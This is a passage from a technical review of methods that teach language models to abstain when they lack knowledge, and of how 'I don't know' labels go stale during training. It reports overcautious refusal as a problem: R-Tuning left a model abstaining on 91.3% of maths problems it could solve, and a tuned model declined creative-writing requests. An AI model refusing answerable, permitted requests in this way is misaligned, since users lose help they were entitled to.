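| Adapter trained on earlier checkpoints | 0.834 | 0.759 | 0.871 | 0.821 |
| Adapter trained on the tested checkpoints | 0.890 | 0.825 | 0.888 | 0.855 |

For Marin, self-consistency scores 0.886 on all questions, close to the oracle's 0.890, but on the contrast sets it scores only 0.760 against the oracle's 0.825. That is only slightly above the 0.735 scored by an estimator that ignores the questions and always favors the later checkpoint, which does well because later checkpoints are right more often.

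Another measure in the study corrects for this by giving equal weight to questions that the model learned to answer and questions that it forgot how to answer. On this measure, Marin's right answer had the higher confidence in about 67% of pairs with self-consistency, 70% with the adapter from earlier checkpoints and 73% with the oracle. For Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 67%, 74% and 75%. On TriviaQA, the adapters from earlier checkpoints scored 61–67% across the three models. The difficulty rule alone would give 50%, so the adapters must have used more than difficulty.

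This signal may not reflect current knowledge, though. The adapters see the proposed answer, and an old checkpoint may rate the right answer as more plausible than a wrong one even if it wouldn't have produced it. Wang and colleagues checked this by leaving the adapter on an early checkpoint and having it rate the later checkpoints' answers. For Marin on Jeopardy, this scored 0.843 on the contrast sets, better than the oracle. Moving the adapter to the later checkpoint beat leaving it on the early one in only three of six combinations of model and dataset. Self-consistency passed the equivalent test in five of six.

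A separate model can also judge answers in this way. Wang and colleagues tested one trained to predict whether other models' answers are right. Without access to Olmo's internal activity, it scored 0.808 on the TriviaQA contrast sets for Olmo 3 7B, compared with 0.795 for the oracle. For Olmo 3 32B, where it more often lacked the knowledge to answer the questions itself, it scored only 0.727, compared with 0.827 for the oracle. A model that decides whether to abstain before drafting an answer can't use this shortcut.

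### What the confidence adapters learned

Training one adapter on several early checkpoints worked better than training it on the last of them alone, but the benefit varied. For Marin on Jeopardy, the AUC on the contrast sets rose from 0.562 to 0.759, and the balanced measure from 62% to 70%. On TriviaQA, the AUC rose from 0.642 to 0.806, but the balanced measure stayed at about 61%, and the adapter had mostly become more confident in later checkpoints overall. For the Olmo models, the AUC changed by between −0.002 and +0.029.

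Some features may happen to predict one checkpoint's mistakes without reflecting what it knows. Such features are less likely to work on several checkpoints, so training on several should favour a more general signal. In a control experiment by Wang and colleagues, most of the benefit seemed to come from exposing the adapter to several sets of weights rather than from the extra answers. The standard recipe for "I don't know" labels doesn't provide this exposure, because it tests one checkpoint and starts training from the same one.

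Adapters carried over to later checkpoints much better than to earlier ones. An Olmo 3 7B adapter from the 10% checkpoint scored 0.870 on the finished model, close to the 0.885 of an adapter trained there. An adapter from the finished model scored only 0.671 on the 10% checkpoint. The researchers suggest that features which form early tend to persist, while an adapter trained late may depend on features that did not exist earlier. The better transfer to later checkpoints is encouraging for fixed labels, because developers need them to work there. But these scores cover all questions, so the 0.870 shows that the adapter still works on the new weights and gives little evidence about whether it follows changes in knowledge.

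In the random-label test, Wang and colleagues trained one adapter on two checkpoints, with correct labels for one and random labels for the other. Its score generally collapsed on the checkpoint with random labels but didn't drop on the other. So an adapter that works well on one checkpoint may have learned nothing that works on the next. We can't infer from this test how often ordinary training produces such an adapter, because the random labels trained this one to fail.

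Even training on the right checkpoint didn't produce a fully general signal of whether the model knows an answer. When the researchers tested TriviaQA-trained Olmo 3 7B adapters on biomedical questions, the oracle's score on the contrast sets fell from 0.795 to 0.691 and the earlier adapter's from 0.748 to 0.680. Similarly, Kadavath and colleagues found that their trivia-trained predictor of P(IK) did poorly on story completion. Part of what these predictors learn seems to be about the subject matter.

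### Self-reports that follow a changed model

The best evidence that fixed labels can teach a model to keep its self-reports current as it changes comes from a different task. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models to report how removing part of a prompt would change their behaviour. For example, they recorded how Qwen3-8B answered MMLU questions with and without a line such as "Hint: A", then trained it to report whether its answer would change without the hint, and to what. All the labels came from the model before this training, but the training also changed how it responded to the hints, so some labels became false.

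Guo and colleagues compared the trained model's reports on new questions with its old and current behaviour. Where the two behaviours differed, the reports matched the current one 79% of the time. The figure was 82% in a task about judging people in Reddit stories and 63% in one about refusing requests depending on the user's stated role. If the model had learned only to reproduce its labels, its reports should have matched the old behaviour more often.

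The researchers trained a fresh copy of the starting model on the changed model's behaviour. It predicted that behaviour correctly 78.5% of the time, compared with about 88% for the changed model itself, so the behaviour being easier to predict doesn't fully explain the changed model's accuracy. The researchers also copied internal activity from one prompt to another. The effects on the changed model's answers and on its reports had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.20 in the starting model. This suggests that training taught the model to use some of the same internal process for answering and for reporting. The evidence was weaker for answers without a hint, where the correlation appeared in only one direction of copying.

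The result depended on limiting how far the model's behaviour could change. Guo and colleagues trained with

loss = (loss on the reports) + λ × (change from the starting model's answers),

where the second term is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, the KL divergence. With λ at 1, the model's behaviour still matched the starting model's about 86% of the time during training. With λ at 0, which is ordinary fine-tuning on the reports alone, this fell to about 54%, and the reports then fitted the old behaviour better than the new. A λ of about 0.005 was enough to reverse this.

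The researchers suspected that success depended on how well the labels agreed with the current model. To test this, they regenerated the labels at every training step and made a chosen share of them wrong. The reports tracked current behaviour when at least 70% of the labels were right, but became poor when 60% or fewer were. In all these runs, the model's behaviour matched the starting model's only about half the time, so staying close to the labels mattered more than staying close to the starting model.

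The 70% figure is not a general threshold, because it comes from an experiment in which Guo and colleagues used five times their usual learning rate. They raised it because even a large share of wrong labels did little damage at the usual rate. In another experiment, they trained Qwen entirely on labels describing Llama 3.1 8B, which agreed with Qwen's own labels on only 53% of examples. Qwen's reports still matched its current behaviour better than they matched Llama's, though their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%.

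Some other results don't fit the researchers' explanation. Higher learning rates moved the model further from its labels, which should have weakened the effect, but they strengthened it. With LoRA, the effect appeared at ranks of 96 and above but not at 80 or below. (The rank sets how many weights the adapter has.) The model's behaviour changed at every rank, so a lack of change to track doesn't explain why the small adapters failed. Wang and colleagues used rank 8, which might be one reason their adapters tracked knowledge unreliably, though the tasks are too different to be sure.

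The reports also reflected changes caused by other training data. In one experiment, Guo and colleagues mixed in nonsense questions with arbitrary answers, which the model could only have learned during training. They gave it no examples of reports about these questions, but it still correctly reported how a hint affected its answers on 90.5% of them and on 79.8% of new nonsense questions. A model trained without the nonsense questions could predict this behaviour only at chance. The reports also reflected the changes when the researchers added real conversations, web text, warm and empathetic replies, or blunt refusals.

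In an earlier study, *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) first trained models to predict properties of their own replies, such as whether a number they would give is even. They then fine-tuned the models to behave differently, without any new examples of self-prediction, and the predictions moved towards the new behaviour. This resembles teaching a model to express uncertainty and then training it further. But even before the change in behaviour, self-prediction training had raised GPT-4o's average accuracy only from 32.6% to 49.4%. The method also failed on more complex tasks, such as predicting properties of a story the model would write.

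### How much carries over to "I don't know" labels

None of these studies trained a model on "I don't know" labels, let some of the labels become outdated during ordinary fine-tuning, and then tested whether the model kept abstaining. Some differences between the studies and this experiment strengthen the conclusion, and others weaken it.

Wang and colleagues' labels stayed correct as the model changed, because each one recorded whether a particular answer was right, and "Churchill Downs" remains the right answer whatever the model knows. Their experiments therefore test whether learned confidence carries over to a later checkpoint when none of the labels have become false. It carried over only partly, even under these favourable conditions, which is a reason for caution about "I don't know" labels.

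In Guo and colleagues' experiments, labels became false during training, but the model reported what it would answer, not whether that answer would be right. A model may correctly predict that it would say "California" without any sign that California is wrong. Predicting its own answers could still help a model express uncertainty, because it might learn to notice when it could give any of several answers. But it wouldn't help with a mistake the model makes every time.

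The two kinds of training also differ in format. Guo and colleagues' model answers a question in one prompt and reports on its behaviour in another, so the researchers could hold the answers steady while training the reports. In the standard "I don't know" recipe, the abstention replaces the answer to the same prompt, so penalising any change from the starting model's answers would work against the label. A developer could get closer to the successful set-up by training the model to reply to a separate question, such as "Could you answer this correctly?", while keeping its ordinary answers to the labelled questions steady and using other data to teach it new facts.

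A model may also abstain when the answer is available to it. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (Zheng, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of giving models facts about invented future events. With methods that look up facts and put them in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B abstained 72.53% of the time even when the relevant facts were present, and its average accuracy was 17.09%. Because these facts were in the prompt, the result doesn't show how a model treats facts it learned in training. To discourage this kind of abstention, the paper's own training method marks abstaining as a bad reply to questions about the new facts, and as a good reply only to questions the model still has no way of answering.

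Fixed labels can therefore teach a model to give self-reports that track its changing knowledge, at least when most labels still fit and the training limits how far the model drifts. The changes measured so far might be small enough for this. At least 16% of all the labels in the Natural Questions example would have become false during reinforcement learning, and about 15% of Olmo 3 7B's TriviaQA answers changed sides between the 40% checkpoint and the end of training. In both cases, around 85% of the labels could still fit, which is more than the 70% that Guo and colleagues needed in their noisiest experiment. But their unregularised model was worse at tracking itself, and ordinary fine-tuning on "I don't know" labels usually has no such regularisation.

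A model that learns to consult its knowledge may still abstain on the training questions whose labels have become outdated. Guo and colleagues measured the effect on new questions, so their results don't show whether a model also overrides the false labels it was trained on. If the model memorises those labels as exceptions, the harm stays limited, but repeated training on the same examples will still reinforce its false denials of knowledge.

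An experiment could test this. Researchers would choose questions that a base model can't answer and label half of them "I don't know". During fine-tuning, they would use separate documents to teach the model the answers to a random half of each group. They would check that it can state the new facts when it has to answer, and measure how often it abstains when it doesn't have to. If the model has learned to abstain based on whether it knows the answer, it should abstain much less on the unlabelled questions it has learned to answer than on those it still can't. If it has learned only which questions look hard, it should abstain about equally on both. Comparing labelled and unlabelled questions among the newly learned facts would show how much extra abstention the stale labels cause.

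## What it takes to keep the labels current

A developer can refresh the labels instead of relying on the model to learn to consult its own knowledge. This means testing the current checkpoint again, rewriting the labels that no longer match the results, and continuing training. Published pipelines already include most of the components this requires, but they describe testing the model only once.

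### Pipelines that test the model once

Meta described a large-scale version in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), on the principle that training after pretraining should teach the model to "know what it knows" and not add facts. It has six steps:

1. Take a passage from the pretraining data.
2. Have Llama 3 write a factual question about it.
3. Sample Llama 3's answers to the question.
4. Have Llama 3 mark each answer as right or wrong, using the passage as the key.
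5. Have Llama 3 score how informative each answer is.
6. If the answers are consistently informative and wrong, have Llama 3 write a refusal, which becomes the training target.

Each passage supplies a question and its answer, so the developer can add questions with little work. The informativeness score prevents a reply such as "I'm not sure" from counting as a wrong answer. The description doesn't give the number of samples or a schedule for repeating the test on later checkpoints.

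According to Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), the developers wanted the model to learn as much information as possible in pretraining and to learn its limits in later training. Without that later training, Phi-4 almost never admitted ignorance. When asked for the 297th highest ranked tennis player, it would invent a plausible answer. The developers ran the model several times on each of a set of trivia questions, then trained it to give the correct answer to those it usually got right and to refuse those it usually got wrong. They also had GPT-4o turn each question into an unanswerable one, such as "When did Edgar Greenwood cross the Atlantic Ocean?", and paired it with a refusal. The refusals for these unanswerable questions will rarely become outdated, because later training is unlikely to supply an answer.

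They then used direct preference optimization. If Phi-4 sometimes answered a question correctly, they trained it to prefer the correct answer to a refusal. If it sometimes answered wrongly, they trained it to prefer a refusal to the wrong answer. Many questions got both kinds of preference pair. Whatever the model knows, a right answer is better than a refusal and a refusal is better than a wrong answer, so these preferences can't become false as an "I don't know" label can. The choice of pairs can still go out of date. If the model never gave the right answer in the test but learns it later, the data contain a pair that favours refusing and none that favours answering.

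Becker and colleagues at the language-technology company AppTek published a more thorough test in 2026. For each factual claim in a training reply, GPT-5 mini writes five differently worded questions. The base model answers each one twice, and GPT-5 mini judges whether each answer supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. The claim counts as known if at least two questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. GPT-5 mini then rewrites the reply without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same prompts, training on these replies raised the share of supported claims in a 4-billion-parameter model's biographies from 36.0% to 56.2%. It also raised the number of requests the model declined from 4 to 252 out of 500.

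An experiment by Becker and colleagues suggests that a refresh has to cover the answers in the training data as well as the "I don't know" labels. They kept the same 302 refusals and 1,777 prompts with answers, but varied the share of factual claims in those answers that the base model knew. When it knew all of them, the tuned model declined 214 of the 500 biographies. When it knew half, the tuned model declined 13, and when it knew none, 4. The same refusals had almost no effect when the answers contained facts the base model didn't know. If a model forgets facts during training, the answers that contain them may start to weaken the effect of the refusals, so the developer needs to retest those answers too.

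### The parts of a pipeline that follows the model

A pipeline that repeats the test needs six parts. For a model that answers short factual questions, they might be:

1. a pool of 100,000 questions with checkable answers, each in several wordings;
2. a test that samples ten answers to each question from the current checkpoint and requires it to answer;
3. a grader that stays the same throughout training;
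4. a rule that turns the ten marks into a training target;
5. a schedule for repeating the test;
6. a set of questions that the developer keeps out of training, to find ones the model has learned or forgotten.

The model can write the pool's answer key itself. In *Self-training Large Language Models through Knowledge Detection*, Yeo, Ferdinan and colleagues (2024) had the model answer each question with the source document in its prompt, and used that answer as the key. They then sampled ten answers without the document and used a separate classifier to estimate how strongly each one contradicted the key. If the average was above 0.5, they counted the question as unknown and trained the model towards the document-based answer rather than towards abstaining. Combining this with training to abstain requires care, because teaching the model the answer would make an "I don't know" label on the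 same question false.

The grader has to stay the same because otherwise a change in marking will look like a change in knowledge. Llama 3 marked its own answers, which is fine for a single test. In a repeated test, a later checkpoint might mark more leniently and so appear to have learned facts it hadn't. Using a saved copy of one model to grade every checkpoint avoids this.

The developer can use questions kept out of training to check whether the refreshed labels are working. At each refresh, the developer tests the model on these questions and selects those that went from at most two right answers in ten to at least eight, or the reverse. A question whose correctness rate stays at 0.5 would pass this filter by luck only about 0.6% of the time. The developer then asks the selected questions again and lets the model abstain. The model should abstain about as rarely on newly learned questions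 as on those it has always known, and about as often on forgotten questions as on those it never knew. Wang and colleagues' contrast sets are a similar test for confidence scores.

### What a refresh costs

With 100,000 questions and ten answers of 200 tokens each, one refresh requires

100,000 × 10 × 200 = 200 million generated tokens.

By a common rule of thumb, generating a token takes about two arithmetic operations per weight, and training on a token takes about six. If the training examples are also about 200 tokens long, a refresh needs (10 × 2) / 6, or about 3.3 times, as much arithmetic as one training pass over the same questions. A developer who refreshed the labels before every pass would use about three-quarters of the computation for testing. Testing would usually take an even larger share of the time, because generating text token by token uses the hardware less efficiently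 than training does.

The length of the answers affects the token count most. Answers of 20 tokens would bring the total down to 20 million tokens, while 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer would raise it to 2 billion. The grader must also mark a million answers. Becker and colleagues' method also needs ten answers per claim and a stronger model to write the questions and judge the answers. They consider it more useful for diagnosis than for preparing all of a model's fine-tuning data.

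A developer can avoid most of this computation by first checking whether a refresh is necessary. Retesting 1,000 random questions takes 2 million tokens, or 1% of the full amount. If 10% of the labels have changed, this sample estimates that share to within about two percentage points. Forecasting which labels will change, as CRaFT does with its rehearsal run, also takes less computation than repeated testing, but it can't account for facts that appear only in the later training data.

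### How much of the change is noise

Ten answers give only a rough estimate of the correctness rate. Suppose the true rate is 0.4 and the rule counts a question as known if at least five of the ten answers are right. The probability of this is

Σ C(10, *k*) × 0.4^*k* × 0.6^(10 − *k*), summed over *k* from 5 to 10, ≈ 0.37,

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* answers are right. The question therefore gets the wrong label 37% of the time. With 30 samples this falls to about 18%, and with 100 samples to about 3%, but 100 samples would cost 2 billion tokens per refresh.

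If the developer tests this question twice without training the model in between, the two labels will differ with probability 2 × 0.37 × 0.63, or about 47%. If a fifth of the pool has a correctness rate near 0.4, about 9% of all the labels will change between two refreshes even if the model has learned and forgotten nothing. To measure this noise, the developer can test one checkpoint twice and count the labels that differ. Only changes beyond that number are evidence that the model's knowledge has changed.

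Using two thresholds also helps. The developer could change "I don't know" to an answer only when at least seven of the ten samples are right, and change an answer to "I don't know" only when at most three are. At a true rate of 0.4, an "I don't know" label would then change wrongly about 5% of the time, compared with 37% under the single threshold. But real changes would take longer to register. If the model's rate rises to 0.6, each refresh would correct the label 38% of the time, instead of 83%.

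### Hard labels or graded confidence

A label that allows only "answer" or "abstain" turns a small measurement error into the opposite target. With a graded target, the same error only changes the stated confidence a little. If a model states confidence *c* in an answer that is right with probability *r*, its expected squared error is

*r*(1 − *r*) + (*c* − *r*)².

The second term is the penalty for an inaccurate target. If ten samples give a target of 0.5 when the true rate is 0.4, the penalty is 0.01. If the model's rate later rises from 0.4 to 0.8 and the target stays at 0.4, the penalty is 0.16. An "I don't know" label, read as zero confidence, would then have a penalty of 0.64. Graded targets also go stale, in a sense sooner than "I don't know" labels, because any change in the rate makes them slightly wrong, but the penalty grows gradually with the size of the change.

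Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Distillation*, describe a complete method for producing graded targets. They sample each question 100 times, group the answers that mean the same thing, and record how often each one appears. A model can consistently repeat a wrong answer, so they fit a curve that converts each frequency into the share of answers at that frequency that are right. For example, if answers that appear in 90 of 100 samples are right 70% of the time, their confidence becomes 0.7. They divide the confidence scale into five equal levels, from "very low" to "very high", attach the matching phrase to each answer, and fine-tune the model on the result.

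On questions about social situations, Llama 3.2 3B's stated confidence then separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.784. A method that draws 20 samples for every question a user asks scored 0.601. Llama's AUC fell to 0.680 without the step that converts frequencies to probabilities. The training data need some wrong answers with low confidence attached, but these also teach the model to give wrong answers. In a smaller model, allowing up to three wrong answers per question raised the AUC from 0.723 to 0.757 but lowered accuracy from 52.9% to 44.7%.

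Hager and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of 20,000 questions, or 2 million in all. A refresh in the worked example takes half as many answers, spread over five times as many questions. They did this only once, so their labels describe the model before it was trained on them.

### When abstaining confirms itself

A model that has learned to abstain gives few right answers when tested, whether or not it knows them. If the test lets it abstain with probability *a*, the share of right answers will be roughly

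(1 − *a*) × *r*.

Suppose a model abstains on a question half the time, but would answer correctly 80% of the time if it had to answer. Its measured rate of correct answers is 40%, so under a 50% threshold the question gets an "I don't know" label. Training on this label raises abstention to, say, 90%. At the next refresh, the measured rate is 8%, so the label looks even better justified. The model's knowledge hasn't changed, and further refreshes will never correct the mistake.

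The test therefore has to require an answer. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) do this in two passes in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* In the first pass, the model may answer or refuse. In the second, they repeat only the questions it refused, with a prompt that no longer allows refusals, and grade the answers. The second pass adds little computation when the model seldom refuses.

A change of prompt may be enough to make an abstaining model answer. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained on prompts, half of which told it to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When every test prompt omitted this instruction, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. That is bad for users, but it suggests that some trained models stop abstaining when the prompt no longer mentions it. If a model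 still abstains, the developer can write the start of its reply, such as "The answer is", and let it finish the sentence. The developer can also count only the samples that contain an answer, but a model that abstains 90% of the time needs about 100 samples to produce ten answers.

The two passes also provide a measure for comparing checkpoints. Pan and colleagues' Refusal Index is the rank correlation between how likely a model is to refuse a question and how likely it is to get it wrong when made to answer. It is 1 if the model always refuses harder questions more often than easier ones. They estimate it by counting how many refused and unrefused questions the model gets right and wrong, and assuming a standard statistical form for the relationship between the two probabilities. When they used prompts to make five models refuse more or less, a common accuracy score changed by 54% on average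 and the index by about 18%, ignoring whether it rose or fell. (The paper's own average for the index is 7%, because it lets rises and falls cancel.)

*Phi-4 Technical Report* shows how the common F1 score can mislead. In its example, a model initially gets 6% of a hard question set right and 94% wrong. After training, it gets 3% right and 3% wrong and refuses the rest. Most users would prefer the trained model, but its F1 score falls from 6% to 5.6%, so a developer who picked checkpoints by F1 would discard it.

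### Questions the model has already trained on

Retesting the model on its training questions can be misleading even if it is required to answer. A model that has seen "Churchill Downs" several times as the target for one question may repeat it for that exact wording but fail when a user phrases the question differently. The model will therefore seem to know the answers it was trained to give better than it does. Training it to say "I don't know" to a question gives no such help, and may even make the answer harder to produce. Both effects make the old labels look right. The retest should use wordings that were never in the training data, and the developer should check the results against facts that were never in it.

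Hager and colleagues provide some evidence of the damage. They applied uncertainty distillation to two small models, one of which had already been trained on questions from the set used to make the labels. Distillation gave the other model an AUC of 0.751, compared with 0.667 for a simple baseline that used the probabilities of the answer's tokens. For the model already trained on the questions, the confidence levels were still informative, with an AUC of 0.873, but the baseline's AUC was higher, at 0.892.

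### Stronger models leave fewer questions to learn from

Training a model to answer "I don't know" requires questions it can't answer, and these get scarcer as models improve. A model that can answer half of a 100,000-question pool leaves 50,000 such questions. If it can answer 95%, only 5,000 remain, and mistakes in the answer key become a serious problem. If 3% of the key is wrong, the grader will mark about 2,850 of the model's right answers as wrong, so more than a third of the "I don't know" labels will be on questions the model can answer. For the model that can answer only half the pool, about 3% of the labels would be wrong in this way.

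*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (Hager, Zeng and Andrews, 2026), a study from Johns Hopkins University and Microsoft, argues that writing harder questions can't solve this for long. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, cost about $120,000 to make. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, the best models' scores rose from under 10% to over 60% within a year of its release.

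One proposed method makes a copy of the model artificially ignorant, either by switching off random parts of its attention layers (dropout) or by training it to unlearn a set of easy science questions. It then asks the weakened copy 1,000 easy questions and trains a simple classifier, or probe, to predict from the copy's internal activity whether it will be right. The probe is then attached to the original model and tested on hard questions. Because the labels describe the weakened copy rather than the original, the method works only if ignorance produces similar internal activity in both models.

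The dropout probe had a lower squared error than a probe trained on the unaltered model in 11 of 12 settings, and the unlearning probe did in 10. For Llama 3.1 8B on GPQA, dropout cut the error from 0.494 to 0.227 when the probe read the model's state after it had answered. But Llama answered only 24.7% of these questions correctly, and a probe that always gave a confidence of 24.7% would have an error of 0.247 × 0.753, or 0.186. By the same calculation, the best probe had a lower error than a constant guess in only two of the six combinations of model and question set.

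The probes also often got worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. In the Llama example, the AUC fell from 0.685 to 0.624. Using the weakened copy therefore seems mainly to have lowered the probe's confidence in general. This is useful because the developer wouldn't know the 24.7% in advance, but it doesn't replace questions whose answers the model really doesn't know. Unanswerable questions like those in Phi-4's training data may not replace them either. Hager and colleagues report that training probes on ambiguous or unanswerable questions didn't help with questions that merely exceeded the model's knowledge.

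### A direct test of refreshing

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) compared fixed and refreshed labels in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to predict how likely a given change to a prompt was to change its answer. The labels came from the model's behaviour before training, so they could go stale as its behaviour changed. One kind of training target contained only the probability. The other, called simulation, quoted the model's answers to both versions of the prompt before the probability.

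Every 30, 62 or 125 training steps, they picked 100 or 1,000 examples, ran the current model on them again and overwrote the old labels. The results on separate examples were these, where a higher AUC and a lower squared error are better:

| Refresh | Simulation, AUC | Simulation, squared error | Probability only, AUC | Probability only, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.731 | 0.217 | 0.667 | 0.290 |
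| 100 examples every 125 steps | 0.719 | 0.214 | 0.652 | 0.271 |
| 100 examples every 62 steps | 0.723 | 0.210 | 0.643 | 0.244 |
| 100 examples every 30 steps | 0.724 | 0.213 | 0.678 | 0.281 |
| 1,000 examples every 125 steps | 0.725 | 0.209 | 0.633 | 0.254 |
| 1,000 examples every 62 steps | 0.718 | 0.214 | 0.641 | 0.273 |
| 1,000 examples every 30 steps | timed out | timed out | 0.693 | 0.223 |

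Refreshing the labels added 25–60% to the training time. Zeng and colleagues saw no gain in quality and recommend against it in this setting. In their view, the model's behaviour had changed too little after about 250 steps for the new labels to differ much from the old ones.

The AUC results support them. Refreshing never improved AUC for the simulation targets. The two small gains for the probability-only targets are probably chance, because five repeated runs without refreshing averaged 0.708, higher than either refreshed run. But squared error fell in all 11 runs that finished, in one case from 0.290 to 0.223. AUC measures only whether the model ranks the examples correctly, while squared error also reflects whether the stated probabilities are too high or too low, which is what matters for calibration. The improvement needs repeating because these are single runs, but "no quality gain"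 is too strong.

Most of the refreshes were also small. The training set had roughly 16,900 examples, and the best checkpoints mostly came after two passes, or about 260 steps. By then, the runs that refreshed 100 examples at a time had rewritten at most 800 labels, under 5% of the total. This is also why they added so little time compared with the full refresh in the worked example.

In reinforcement learning on the same task, refreshing the labels lowered the AUC from 0.700 to between 0.506 and 0.665. It was lowest when the researchers refreshed 500 examples every six steps. Small drift in the model's behaviour can't explain the drop, because the new labels would then have been nearly the same as the old ones. Noise in the new labels or the difficulty of learning a moving target might explain it, but the paper doesn't establish the cause. On a broader set of self-prediction tasks, a model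 trained with a light refresh scored about the same as one trained without (0.039 and 0.037, where 0 is no better than a simple guess).

The result should transfer to short fine-tuning runs that train a small adapter, add few facts and start from the checkpoint that supplied the labels, but not to long training on new facts, reinforcement learning that improves recall, or labels that a developer reuses after a later training stage. In the Natural Questions example, reinforcement learning would have made many labels false. Even short runs can change a model a lot, as Guo and colleagues found when they put no limit on the drift. Retesting 1,000 questions takes little compute, so a developer can measure the drift instead of assuming it is small.

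### Training uncertainty last

The easiest way to avoid repeatedly refreshing the labels is to leave uncertainty training until the end. The developer bases the labels on the checkpoint produced by all the other stages, so only the uncertainty training itself can make them stale. Reinforcement learning fits this plan less well, but it already samples answers from the current model, so it can estimate the boundary of the model's knowledge during training.

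When uncertainty training comes last, no later stage will repair its side effects. Becker and colleagues' tuned model refused 30 of 541 prompts in a test of following instructions, and most of these asked for creative writing, for which knowledge hardly mattered. This order can also reduce the number of correct answers a model gives, as it did in the experiment where uncertainty training came after safety training.

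More training usually follows what was meant to be the last stage, because developers update their models and customers fine-tune them further. This training can change what the model knows, but it can also make the model less likely to abstain without changing its knowledge. These problems need different fixes, and the developer can tell them apart by requiring the model to answer the questions it used to abstain on. If it now gets many of them right, the labels are out of date and need updating. If it gets as many wrong as before but no longer abstains when given the choice, the old labels are still correct and the developer can train on them again.

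## Rewards that need no record of what the model knows

Reinforcement learning samples answers from the current model at every step, so a developer can score those answers directly instead of using them to write labels. Scoring requires an answer key and a grader that compares each answer with it. The key contains facts about the world, not about the model, so the developer never has to record what the model knows.

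### When answering pays

The values used earlier to weigh false doubt against false confidence can serve as the reward: 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −*c* for a wrong answer. At a correctness rate of *r*, the expected reward for answering is

*r* − *c*(1 − *r*) = (1 + *c*)*r* − *c*.

Abstaining always scores 0, so answering scores higher on average when *r* is above the threshold, *c*/(1 + *c*). The threshold is 0.5 when the penalty for an error is 1, 0.75 when it is 3 and 0.9 when it is 9.

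In the question from the discussion of fixed labels, the correctness rate rises from 0.2 to 0.8 during training. With *c* = 1, the expected reward for answering rises from −0.6 to +0.6, so the best reply changes from abstaining to answering without the developer changing the reward or the answer key.

The training step changes direction too. If the model abstains with probability *a*, its expected reward is (1 − *a*) × [(1 + *c*)*r* − *c*]. The slope of this with respect to the log-odds of abstaining is

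*a*(1 − *a*) × [*c* − (1 + *c*)*r*],

where a positive value pushes the model towards abstaining. For a model that abstains 30% of the time, the slope is +0.126 at a correctness rate of 0.2 and −0.126 at 0.8. A fixed "I don't know" label pushes towards abstaining in both cases.

The factor *a* in this formula is a weakness that fixed labels don't have. If a model abstains once in a thousand replies, the slope at a correctness rate of 0.2 is only 0.0006, because there are almost no abstentions to reward. A fixed label would push this model toward abstaining at nearly full strength. The slope is also close to zero for a model that nearly always abstains, which is one reason this kind of training can get stuck with the model always abstaining.

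### TruthRL

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this reward with *c* = 1 in *TruthRL*. Their prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it was uncertain, so the model produced some abstentions that training could reinforce. They trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of replies to each question and compares each reply's reward with the group's average.

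Suppose a group of ten replies contains five abstentions, one right answer and four wrong ones. The average reward is −0.3, so the abstentions and the right answer are above average and become more likely. If the model later gets four of its five attempts right, the average is +0.3 and the abstentions become less likely. (The paper calls any group with both an abstention and a right answer "anti-abstention". This is too broad, since one right answer among four wrong ones still leaves abstaining above average.)

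Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. Their version of *R-Tuning* wrote "I don't know" beside each question that the model never got right in 256 attempts. They also tried RLKF, an earlier reinforcement method for teaching models to refuse unknown questions, and a two-way reward that gives −1 to abstentions as well as errors. When Llama 3.1 8B had to answer without retrieved documents, the averages over the four sets, in per cent, were these:

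| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| Fine-tuning on reference answers | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0.0 |
| *R-Tuning* | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 |
| RLKF | 24.9 | 34.7 | 40.4 |
| Two-way reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| TruthRL | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |

TruthRL and *R-Tuning* abstained about equally often, but TruthRL answered correctly 11 percentage points more often and incorrectly 13 points less often, so it was much better at choosing when to abstain. For Qwen 2.5 7B, TruthRL gave nearly twice as many right answers as *R-Tuning* (18.6% against 9.8%) and slightly more wrong ones, but the model had answered 22.7% correctly before training. The TruthRL paper's headline result, a fall in wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4%, is for Llama on CRAG with retrieved documents.

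The two methods also differed on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that neither used in training. The untuned model solved 83.0% of them. After R-Tuning it abstained on 91.3% and solved 2.4%, while after TruthRL it solved 84.6%.

These comparisons don't show that stale labels caused the difference, because the methods also train the model differently: *R-Tuning* has it imitate written targets, while TruthRL uses rewards. In a closer test, Wei and colleagues added stored labels to the TruthRL reward. On questions the model had never got right before training, abstaining earned +1 and every other reply earned −1, even a right answer. When the model was given retrieved documents, the average percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones fell from 25.6 to 23.2 points. They attribute the drop to the labels not reflecting changes in the model's knowledge during training.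 That explanation is consistent with the result, but the drop is small enough to be chance. *CalibraRL* (2026) describes a way to vary the reward for abstaining without stored labels, by estimating the model's reliability from the right and wrong answers in the current group.

Wei and colleagues also tried direct preference optimization. With one fixed set of preference pairs, the score (right minus wrong) averaged −10.1 points. When they rebuilt the pairs from the latest checkpoint before each new round of training, the score rose to −4.4, −0.1 and 12.6, then fell to −2.0 in the fourth round. These results support refreshing more strongly than Zeng and colleagues' do, though each round also added training, which may explain part of the gain. TruthRL, which scores new replies throughout training, reached 25.6.

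### Rewarding stated probabilities

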